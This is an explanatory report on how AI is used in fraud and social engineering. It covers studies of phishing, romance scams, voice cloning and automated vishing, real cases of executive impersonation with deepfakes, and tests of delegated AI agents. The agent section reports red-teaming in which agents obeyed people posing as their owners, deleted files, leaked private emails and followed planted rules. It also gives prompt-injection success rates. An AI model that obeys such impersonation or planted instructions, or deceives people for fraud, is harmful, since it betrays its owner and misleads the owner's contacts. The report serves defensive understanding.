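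Extra detail also changed what workers said they would do with emails they didn't trust. They would report 37% of the least detailed ones but 28% of the most detailed, while the share they would just delete rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, tailoring an email helps the attacker even when the recipient distrusts it, because the recipient is less likely to report it and so warn others.

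### A week of friendly messages

An attacker can also spend weeks becoming someone the target trusts. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends a stranger online and eventually steers them into a fake investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, many of them forced into the job by traffickers, and 30 were more senior.

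In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff used scripted text messages to make first contact with victims and build their trust. Senior specialists then took over to get the money. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history, but no interviewee described an operation that ran without people.

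According to the insiders, the main obstacle to automation was that trafficked labour still cost less than access to the models. This is Herley's condition with human work priced far below $20 an hour. Model prices are falling and police raids make compounds more expensive to run, so forced labour may not stay cheaper for long. Managers were also unwilling to automate the final stage because a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation.

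The researchers then tested whether an AI could build trust. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One acquaintance was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that ran mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers believed that both were human. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

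Of the 22 volunteers who finished, ten (46%) installed the productivity app the AI recommended, and four (18%) installed the puzzle app the human recommended. They also reported more trust in the AI, a fairly solid result for so small a sample (p = 0.007). The difference in installs is less certain, because an exact test gives a p-value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many people complied with both requests. Some people may also have installed the productivity app just because they preferred it to the puzzle app.

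The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as a good listener. The experiment shows that an AI can give one person steady attention for a week, which a scam worker with dozens of simultaneous conversations may find hard to match. It doesn't show that an AI is more charming than a skilled fraudster, because the human partners were chatting as part of their regular jobs and had none of the experience or desperation of real scam workers.

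Some volunteers briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses, even after it forgot someone's name. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and it also fits Levine's truth-default theory. Commercial content filters detected none of the simulated conversations of this kind.

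Installing an app at a new friend's request is a small favour. Real scams of this type last longer and take the victim's savings, and the researchers could not ethically test either the longer deception or the loss. But the people who deceived David Slater and the maintainer of XZ Utils also began mostly with friendly or helpful messages, which an AI can now write.

### Cloned voices and automated calls

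Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a cheap commercial service. In one test, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said they were the same person about 80% of the time. They typically said the same of only 11% of pairs of clips from two different people with similar voices.

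In a second test, 300 other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. These rates are better than those Bond and DePaulo found for spotting lies, but a clerk with the same accuracy would still miss about four in ten cloned callers and suspect a third of the genuine ones.

Other research supports this. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that under some conditions listeners could not tell clones from recordings, and tended to label the clones as human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make listeners better at identifying those voices.

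Most of Barrington's clips lasted a few seconds, and the listeners did not know the speakers. Longer clips made it easier to tell real voices from clones, which suggests that a long phone call would give a listener more chances to notice a clone. The effect of knowing the speaker is harder to predict. Someone who has heard a manager's voice for years might notice a small flaw, or might recognise the voice at once and stop listening for flaws. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) slightly supports the second possibility. Its participants often recognised a familiar voice from a clone, and it cites evidence that people can recognise a speaker easily while being only slightly better than chance at noticing that the voice is synthetic. However, the voices belonged to animated or artificial characters, participants were not asked to trust them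 with money, and recognising a voice did not give participants a fuller impression of the person.

For a scam call, the AI also has to hold a conversation. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for vishing, or voice phishing, that phones people and tries to extract information from them. The researchers recruited 240 people to play employees of a fictitious company and gave them both sensitive and harmless information about it. The system obtained sensitive information from 52% of them, including 77% of those who had heard nothing about the risk and 33% of those given the most explicit warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

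The participants were guarding invented secrets for a fictional company, so they had little reason to be careful or fear the consequences of a mistake. The fall from 77% to 33% is more useful than either figure alone, because everyone faced the same artificial conditions. It resembles what Bullée and colleagues found with office keys, where a warning made people considerably less likely to comply, but many still did.

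The system used stock voices, so the experiment tested whether a machine can keep up a pretence by phone, but not how much a familiar voice would add. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) criticises experiments of this kind for measuring whether the attack succeeds without studying how authentic the voice seems to the listener. Figueiredo and colleagues did ask participants about this to some extent, and 68% found the conversation realistic. The models behind the system are now more than two years old.

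### Winning an argument and getting a payment

Some of the strongest results on AI and influence come from research on opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. In text conversations about British policy, the AI shifted people's opinions by about 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

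In a separate experiment, the AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. Participants who had earned a £1 bonus could give some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The experiments give several reasons to doubt that an AI would also be three times as good at talking a clerk into a false payment. The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An email about new bank details is usually short, and its recipient isn't weighing up arguments. The clerk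 already agrees that the supplier should get paid, so the attacker only needs one false fact and a believable sender.

The stakes also differ. The donors were giving a famous charity a pound they had just received, whereas a clerk is spending an employer's money, may need a colleague's approval and could lose their job. However, the AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the months after the political conversations, and that decline would matter less to a fraudster, who needs the effect to last only until the money is paid, than to a political campaign.

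AI persuasion seems most relevant to fraud when the target hesitates. In 27 of the hijacked accounts that Ho and colleagues studied, the attacker had to reassure a doubtful recipient. An AI could answer every doubt immediately and at length, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were largely unable to tell which of the AI's claims were false. But the persuaders in that study were strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's advantage over other strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

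*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to assume that results from politics apply to payments. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model pursued a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, and participants then had the chance to commit money in line with their views. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but its effects differed between the three subjects and between countries. How often it used manipulative tactics also didn't reliably predict whether it succeeded. A company therefore can't judge the danger of a message, such as a polite note from a supplier, by how manipulative it sounds.

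### Imitating someone the target knows

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI posed as a stranger. The senders in Braunschweig, Heiding's research coordinators and Gressel's new friends were all invented. Bethany and colleagues used the names of real supervisors but did not imitate their writing style. Francia and colleagues gave the model a real coworker's name, but it never wrote as that person.

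An AI with access to a hijacked mailbox could copy the owner's greetings and habits, refer to last week's meeting and answer questions as the owner would. Few studies have let an AI imitate a specific person whom the subject knows, so nobody can say how much this would add to the effect of the sender's name alone. It might add little, because people already enter their passwords in response to generic emails that appear to come from their boss, and a better imitation can only fool additional people who would have noticed something wrong. But those may well be the more careful employees, including the ones who approve payments.

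Ethics partly explains the gap. A realistic test would need somebody's private correspondence and use that person's relationships to deceive their colleagues. Volunteers could agree to let an AI imitate them, but their colleagues would still have to be unaware of it.

Good-faith relay has received even less attention. In each of these studies, the AI dealt directly with the person whose click, password or decision the researchers counted. A relay succeeds only if the attacker deceives the first person, that person passes the request on, and the second person acts on a sincere message from someone they trust. The experiments with AI provide evidence only about the first step. The other two involve ordinary human behaviour and could have been tested decades ago, but the nearest attempt, Jagatic and colleagues' test of forwarded messages, went wrong.

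## Real fraud and impersonation cases involving AI

Since at least 2024, some criminals have cloned real managers' voices to deceive the managers' staff. Researchers can't easily do this in experiments, so the criminal cases provide some of the evidence that experiments lack. Most of the details come from prosecutors, police and technology companies, who seldom know how much the AI contributed.

### The $129 million prosecution

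On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), they used "super intelligence", the department's term for AI, to defraud companies around the world. Authorities arrested Jacob Soall in Spain in June, Sharon Hazan in Spain in August and Guy Sheetrit in the United Kingdom in September. The United States has requested their extradition. No court has tested these allegations.

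The scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would receive an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which the group used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive then told the employee to contact a second impostor, posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who told the employee where to wire the money.

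NJTODAY.NEWS's *3 charged in $129 million scheme using AI to impersonate executives* (2026) reports that the money went to accounts in nine countries and that the group converted it to cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say that Soall played the lawyers while Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds. They have described six of the victims:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
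| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These six losses total $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total, and average $5.3 million, compared with a median of $35,000 for successful thefts in Simpson and Moore's BEC data. If the other victims lost as much on average, the group robbed about 24 of the thousands of companies it approached, a success rate of roughly 1% or less. Prosecutors may have picked out the larger losses, in which case there were more victims, but most approaches must still have failed.

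*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes a fraud attempt that failed. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a deal that required a non-disclosure agreement. The employee was told to contact a lawyer and then authorised a transfer of $2.85 million. The firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment. The employee had evidently believed the story, but the firm kept its money because the payment also had to pass through other people.

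### What the second voice does

An employee who finds the chief executive's request odd will probably want to ask somebody else about it. The alleged scheme supplied the lawyer for this purpose, and he or she confirmed that the deal existed. The employee then had two apparent sources for a story that came from one group of thieves.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why this confirmation is worthless:

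odds that the request is genuine, after asking = odds before asking × (chance of a "yes" if it is genuine ÷ chance of a "yes" if it is false)

Suppose the employee starts at even odds that the deal is real. The attacker's lawyer will say yes whether or not it is, so that answer should leave the odds even. If the employee instead finds the law firm's number in a directory and asks for the lawyer there, a yes is much stronger evidence. A lawyer who would always confirm a real deal, but would confirm a false one only one time in 100 (an illustrative figure), would raise the odds to 100 to 1 by saying yes. An employee who calls the attacker's lawyer mistakenly treats that yes as if it came from the lawyer reached through the directory.

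The lawyer also gave the employee a reason to keep quiet. Soall had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which, according to *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026), was designed to convince victims not to discuss the matter with their colleagues. A demand for secrecy sounds routine from a lawyer working on an acquisition, since real deals often require confidentiality, but it might seem strange from a chief executive who has never spoken to the employee before.

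The employee had presumably never heard the lawyer's real voice, so a stranger could play the part without a voice clone. Accounts differ on whether AI helped here too. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, says the men used it to look and sound like the lawyers, but the handwritten script suggests that Soall did much of the performance himself. If so, the men needed AI mainly for the first call. Handing the employee over to the supposed lawyer would have kept that call short, leaving the employee less time to notice the clone.

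### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It concerned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. He then joined a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, but all of them were fake. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

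The false colleagues made the fraud more believable, as the lawyer did in the American case, because each familiar face seemed to confirm that the meeting was real. The technology may have been fairly crude. Hong Kong police believed the thieves had prepared the video in advance from existing footage and added cloned voices. The people on the screen reportedly asked the employee to introduce himself, gave their instructions and ended the meeting without real conversation. Arup said nobody had broken into its systems, and its chief information officer later called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering".

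The Arup case is probably the best evidence that a faked face can change someone's decision, because the employee had doubts before the call and paid after it. In most other cases, there is no way to tell whether an email alone would have been enough. However, the account rests largely on what the employee told the police, and the employee had good reason to describe the deception as convincing after sending thieves $25 million of the company's money.

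### Messages from senior US officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the recipients were current or former officials or their contacts. The impostors tried to build rapport and then get into the recipient's personal accounts, for example by suggesting a move to another messaging service and sending a malicious link. An impostor who succeeded could use the stolen account and its contacts to approach other officials.

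The FBI added in December 2025 that the activity went back to at least 2023. Some impostors asked for money or copies of documents, and some asked the recipient to introduce them to an associate. A recipient who agreed would have unknowingly passed the deception on to the associate, and AI would have played no part in the introduction itself.

The press has named two of the officials. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business executives had received messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and that some heard a voice like hers. Wiles told associates that someone had got into the contacts on her personal phone, which would explain how the impostor knew whom to approach. A few weeks later, an impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, used the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers,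 a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

US officials described the Rubio hoaxes as unsophisticated and unsuccessful, though a foreign minister who was fooled might have kept quiet about it. The hoaxes took little effort to attempt, because a politician's speeches provide plenty of audio for cloning a voice, and an impostor who leaves a voicemail doesn't have to answer questions.

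### A million emails with a forged conversation

Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and other leaders of the recipients' own companies. Nearly 88% of the emails went to users in the United States. They asked accounts departments to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000 for software from ServiceNow, a real supplier that was not involved in the fraud. A forged exchange below the invoice showed the recipient's executive and ServiceNow's president discussing the purchase.

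The forged exchange serves the same purpose as the lawyer, but in writing. The clerk reads what looks like two important people agreeing on the payment, and nobody has to make a call. These emails were elaborate compared with the mostly generic ones that Ho and colleagues studied. But mainly the names and contact details changed from one company to the next, while the story and invoice numbers stayed largely the same. Mail-merge software could have made those changes decades ago.

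Microsoft says the code behind the emails suggests AI was involved, because it contained long explanatory comments and very uniform sections, as AI-written code often does. The company says these signs do not establish how much of the content AI produced. The emails also contained mistakes. One subject line misspelled "payment", and the forged exchange contradicted itself about who was supposed to send the invoice to whom.

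Microsoft, which sells the filters it recommends against such campaigns, does not report whether anyone paid. The thieves wouldn't have needed many successes, because one $50,000 payment from a million emails would bring in five cents per email, far more than an email normally costs to send.

### What AI companies see

Companies that run AI models can sometimes see how attackers prepare the messages that victims receive. In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini models to research people and plan how to approach them. A North Korean group known for posing as recruiters had used Gemini to profile possible targets and look up jobs and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. An Iranian group had given it a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that the target was likely to respond to. Czybik and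 colleagues automated this same kind of research for about three cents a person.

OpenAI's report that month described accounts that used ChatGPT in a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. It also described accounts that helped people pose as law firms and real lawyers to approach victims who had lost money to earlier frauds.

These reports mostly describe existing operations that use AI for research, translation and drafting, which matches what scam workers told Gressel and colleagues. A 2025 report from Anthropic suggests a larger change in one area. North Korean workers in remote technical jobs seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Anthropic's model Claude, so AI let them keep up an impersonation they could not have managed alone.

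An AI company sees only what people do with its own models, so it can't detect a thief who runs an open model on a private computer. It also rarely learns whether the target believed the message. Companies also choose which cases to publish, so their reports are good evidence of how some attackers use AI, but poor evidence of how many do.

### The FBI's first count

The FBI's annual internet crime report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. It recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Very little of that was business email compromise (BEC).

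| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| BEC | $3.05 billion | about $30 million | 1.0% |

The FBI says the AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it. Someone who loses money after watching a fake video of a celebrity praising an investment may well realise later that it was fake, but a clerk who pays a false invoice has no way to know whether a person or a model wrote the email. This could explain much of the difference between 7% and 1%, even if thieves used AI equally often in both kinds of fraud.

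The average loss was about $222,000 in the 135 business email compromise (BEC) complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $123,000 across all BEC complaints. The difference may arise because thieves save cloned voices for bigger thefts, or because victims who lose more look harder for an explanation.

The Manhattan indictment allows a rough check on the FBI's $30 million figure. If the alleged thefts of $129 million were spread evenly over the scheme's 20 months, about $77 million fell in 2025. One group would then have stolen more than twice as much with AI as the FBI recorded for all AI-linked BEC that year. The comparison is imperfect because the thefts may have been uneven, at least one large victim was British, and some companies may have gone to the police without filing a complaint with IC3. Even so, it strongly suggests that the true share is well above 1%.

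SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum. The true total is probably higher, but some complaints will wrongly attribute the fraud to AI. A victim fooled by a skilled human impersonator or an ordinary email may prefer to blame AI.

A low share could also mean that AI is of limited use in BEC. Rimasauskas stole more than $120 million without AI, and in Bethany and colleagues' experiment the supervisor's name mattered far more than whether AI had written the email. If a plain email that seems to come from the right person already works, a thief has little reason to clone a voice.

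### Whether AI changes the degree or the kind

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The same may be true of AI-assisted fraud, but the centre was writing mainly about hacking, so its judgement carries less weight for a phone call from someone impersonating a chief executive.

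Earlier cases support the same view more directly. In an Israeli case reported by Fox News, the defendants allegedly phoned companies in Europe, posed as senior executives and told staff to transfer large sums. The story doesn't mention AI, and it puts the worldwide cost of such scams at $1.8 billion in two years. Faking a face isn't new either. In 2015 and 2016 a gang posed as France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, in phone and video calls to wealthy people, with one member wearing a silicone mask. They asked for help paying secret ransoms and took about €55 million.

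The opposing view is that, because of AI, a person's voice and face no longer prove their identity. Before AI, few people could have hired a mask-maker and a mimic for every company on a list of thousands. Most employees could sensibly settle doubts about a request by hearing their boss's voice, and the Arup employee seems to have relied on the video call for the same reason.

The US Department of Justice has described a case in which senior staff at a telecommunications company's American subsidiary allegedly ran a fraud involving a former employee. When the human resources department in Malaysia wanted an exit interview with him, the senior staff allegedly found someone to impersonate him. Human resources then requested a video call, which would once have been a fairly demanding test of identity, and the impostor allegedly appeared with the former employee's face, supplied by an AI program.

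The two views are easier to reconcile if one is about the attacker's costs and the other about what the target can conclude. Bayes' rule connects them. Assume that the real boss always sounds right, that no human mimic ever does, and that a clone passes 80% of the time, as in one of Barrington and colleagues' tests. How much a familiar voice should reassure an employee then depends on how many fraudulent callers use clones:

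| Fraudulent callers who use a clone | Hearing the boss's voice multiplies the odds that the call is genuine by |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 10 | 12.5 |
| All | 1.25 |

As voice cloning gets cheaper and more thieves use it, a voice gradually goes from near-proof of identity to almost no evidence of it, which changes what an employee can reasonably believe. The figures are only illustrative, because the listeners in Barrington's study did not know the speakers.

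A familiar voice or face is no longer good evidence of identity on a call that someone else set up, as the thieves did in the Manhattan and Arup cases. It can still be evidence when the employee places the call. A clone doesn't let a thief answer the chief executive's own phone, so an employee who hangs up and calls a number already in the company directory should still reach the real person.

For written fraud, the evidence favours the first view. The Microsoft campaign and the Braunschweig experiment both used messages that a person could have written, but produced them cheaply enough to make sending far more of them practical. For calls, the second view looks right for any company whose executives have been recorded in public. The number of thieves who clone voices is still unknown, and the FBI has only one year of figures, which is too little to show a trend.

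## Tests and incidents involving AI agents that act for a person

Some people now have an AI agent that reads their messages before they do and can reply in their name. An attacker may have to get past the agent to reach its owner. If the attacker gains control of the agent, they can use it to write to the people who trust its owner.

### What a delegated agent holds

A delegated agent uses its owner's accounts and can often see the owner's contacts and what the owner has written to each of them. Anything it sends from those accounts arrives under the owner's name, and so carries the owner's reputation. An attacker once had to take over a mailbox to get all of this.

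Two such agents reached the mass market in autumn 2026. Meta introduced Muse on 8 September, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as secure, private and for everyone. OpenAI followed later that month with Dots. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both can reach emails, logins and calendar events. Dots also works with Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*), so it can be present where colleagues ask each other for things.

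Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the owner connects. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and launched it in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that just over 3 million people gave it at least one instruction a week. Connecting Muse to email or a calendar is among its popular uses, according to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov,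 2026) reports that people buy so much through Muse that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. These figures don't show how many users let Muse send email or make payments without asking them.

Trust can go wrong around such an agent in three ways:

- Someone falsely claims to be the agent's owner, or a colleague of the owner, and the agent obeys.
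- An attacker takes over the account of a real contact, and the agent obeys text in a message from that account.
- Other people act on what the agent sends because it comes from its owner.

A remedy for one of these may not help with the others. For example, strict identity checks would stop someone posing as the owner, but a message from a supplier's hijacked mailbox would pass them.

### Instructions that make an agent careless

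In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how much an email agent's choice of which messages to act on depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that set its role and priorities. Litvak gave 11 models ten system prompts and 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing, for a total of 220,000 judgements. For each email, the model had to either go ahead with the link in it or block it.

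Six of the ten prompts ran from very cautious to very permissive. These are the averages across all 11 models:

| What the system prompt emphasised | Phishing let through | Honest email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| A balance of both | 30% | 30% |
| Trusting the context | 37% | 32% |
| Being helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Nothing in particular | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

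GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, had the widest range of results. When told to put security first, it let through less than 1% of phishing emails, but it also blocked more than 80% of legitimate email, which made it unusable. When told that it was an executive assistant whose main concern was avoiding delays, it let through 97% of phishing emails. Many owners would give an assistant that second instruction without thinking of it as a security decision.

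If 10 emails in 1,000 are false, as in the earlier example of the clerk, an average security-first agent would let through about one of them and block about 564 honest emails. An efficiency-first agent would let through five or six and block about 257. The people in Bond and DePaulo's experiments would have missed about five and wrongly suspected 386. Changing an agent's general attitude therefore mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, as telling people to be suspicious does.

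More specific instructions did better at first. When Litvak told GPT-4o-mini to rely mainly on whether the addresses in an email agreed, it caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the honest ones. But 98.4% of the honest emails in the test passed that check. The same model blocked 72% of 100 extra honest emails that failed it. It also caught only 30% of 73 phishing emails whose senders had made the addresses agree.

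On those 73 emails, models with no particular guidance caught 81% on average, compared with 43% for models given the specific rule. Some models given the rule detected something else odd but accepted the email anyway because the clue the rule relied on looked right. An owner who gives an agent one simple test for honesty may replace better judgement the agent already had.

Litvak compares the 97% with human failure rates of roughly 9% to 20% in simulated phishing campaigns. This comparison makes the agents look worse than they are, because the 97% is the worst result from 110 combinations of model and prompt. Also, people who don't click on a simulated email may never have opened it, whereas the models had to judge every one.

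The test also left out the most capable models, on the grounds that they are too slow and expensive for sorting mail. That choice still looks realistic, because OpenAI now has Dots send different tasks to different models, some of which use less computing power than its best one. The model that handles an owner's mail may therefore not be the one that does best in security tests.

Nearly all the honest emails referred to earlier dealings with the recipient, such as a previous thread or a shared document. But the models had no record of the recipient's relationships, so they could not check whether those dealings had taken place. The experiment therefore shows how an agent judges an email from its text alone, and is weak evidence of how an agent with access to years of correspondence would treat a message from a long-standing supplier.

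### False owners and false colleagues

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had owners, acquaintances and past conversations. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, and gave them email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

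A researcher took the Discord display name of Chris, the owner of an AI agent called Ash. In a conversation where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed, so the trick failed. The researcher then opened a new private conversation under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier refusals there, and accepted the researcher as Chris based on the name and tone. It deleted its memory and settings files and gave the researcher administrative access.

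Several researchers tried to pose as an owner and failed before someone found this weakness. A single attempt was therefore unlikely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying.

Agents sometimes disclosed private information to someone posing as the owner's colleague. A researcher told another agent, Jarvis, that he was working on a project that involved its owner and had a deadline coming up. The owner and his personal details were invented. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number that was in one of the emails, but when the researcher asked for the emails themselves, it sent them without removing the number, bank details or medical information. In a separate test, Ash gave somebody who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the person asking.

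Jarvis seems to have protected the number when the person asked for it explicitly, but it didn't check whether that person should be reading the owner's mail at all. A human assistant could make the same mistake. Clorox alleges in its lawsuit that help desk agents did something similar when they reset passwords for a caller without asking who he was.

The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, did better in a different test. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that a thief had taken over Andy's accounts. Neither agent believed this. When the researcher offered to prove his identity, Doug replied that accepting such proof would mean "letting you define what counts as proof", which is the reasoning behind an independent check.

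The agents then made the mistake of asking Andy's Discord account whether Andy still controlled it. If the account had been stolen, the thief would have answered. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although both relied on the same account. The employees in the Manhattan case made much the same error when they took the supposed lawyer's word as a second opinion.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. The software was at an early stage and often broke down. The study doesn't allow a fair comparison between Kimi and Claude because the researchers did not give both the same requests.

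### Text that an agent obeys

An attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can use prompt injection, planting an instruction in something the agent will read, without pretending to be the agent's owner. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse". The same weakness led David C to call language models confusable deputies.

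In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a rules document for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit it and later added new rules. Ash followed these too, removing people from the server and trying to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being told to. That agent received an attacker's rules from an agent it had dealt with before, much as a clerk receives false bank details from an account manager who believes them.

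Other attempts failed. In one series of tests, an agent rejected instructions hidden in coded text and in an image, as well as more than 14 variations on a false claim to special authority. Shapira and colleagues warn that these refusals don't prove much, since a slightly different attempt might have worked.

Newer models resist planted instructions far better, at least in tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report, or system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Across 19 scenarios, a single attack succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Doug and Mira, and 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview.

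This matters a lot to an attacker who can try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give an 86% chance of at least one success against the older model and a 1% chance against the newer one. A hundred attempts would raise the chance against the newer model to nearly 10%, but according to the summary, the measured rate after 100 attempts was still near zero, so repetition seems to help less than this calculation suggests.

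Later results have mostly held or extended that progress. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Claude Mythos 5 got the best score yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, attackers who adapted their attempts against a coding agent had a 0.41% success rate when the agent used Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

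Small success rates can still matter at the scale of a consumer product. If an attacker could reach 3 million agents with one planted message each, a success rate of 0.1% would mean 3,000 compromised agents. An attacker who wants many small thefts would care more about that total than about the rate. These numbers are only an illustration, because Muse and Dots do not run on Anthropic's models, and specialists designed the benchmark's attacks.

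The same models have improved less at questioning people who claim authority. The September card reports that, when models acted as agents without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on another of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, says that resistance to planted instructions improved but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at questioning claims of authorisation it could not verify. An attacker facing such a model might do better by posing as someone with authority than by hiding instructions in a document.

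An agent could also pass every prompt injection test and still pay a thief. Suppose the clerk's employer has told its agent to keep supplier records up to date, and an attacker writes from the supplier's hijacked account that the bank details have changed. The message contains no hidden command, and suppliers do make such requests. An agent that updates the record is doing its job, as a deceived clerk would be. Prompt injection tests don't measure this kind of deception, although it is the closest equivalent to ordinary business email compromise.

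### Messages that come from the owner's agent

There is much less evidence on how people respond to a message from a compromised agent. After the main two weeks of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher again posed as Ash's owner and told Ash to warn as many people as possible about an invented man who was supposedly planning violence. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list. Within minutes, several recipients asked the researcher about the message.

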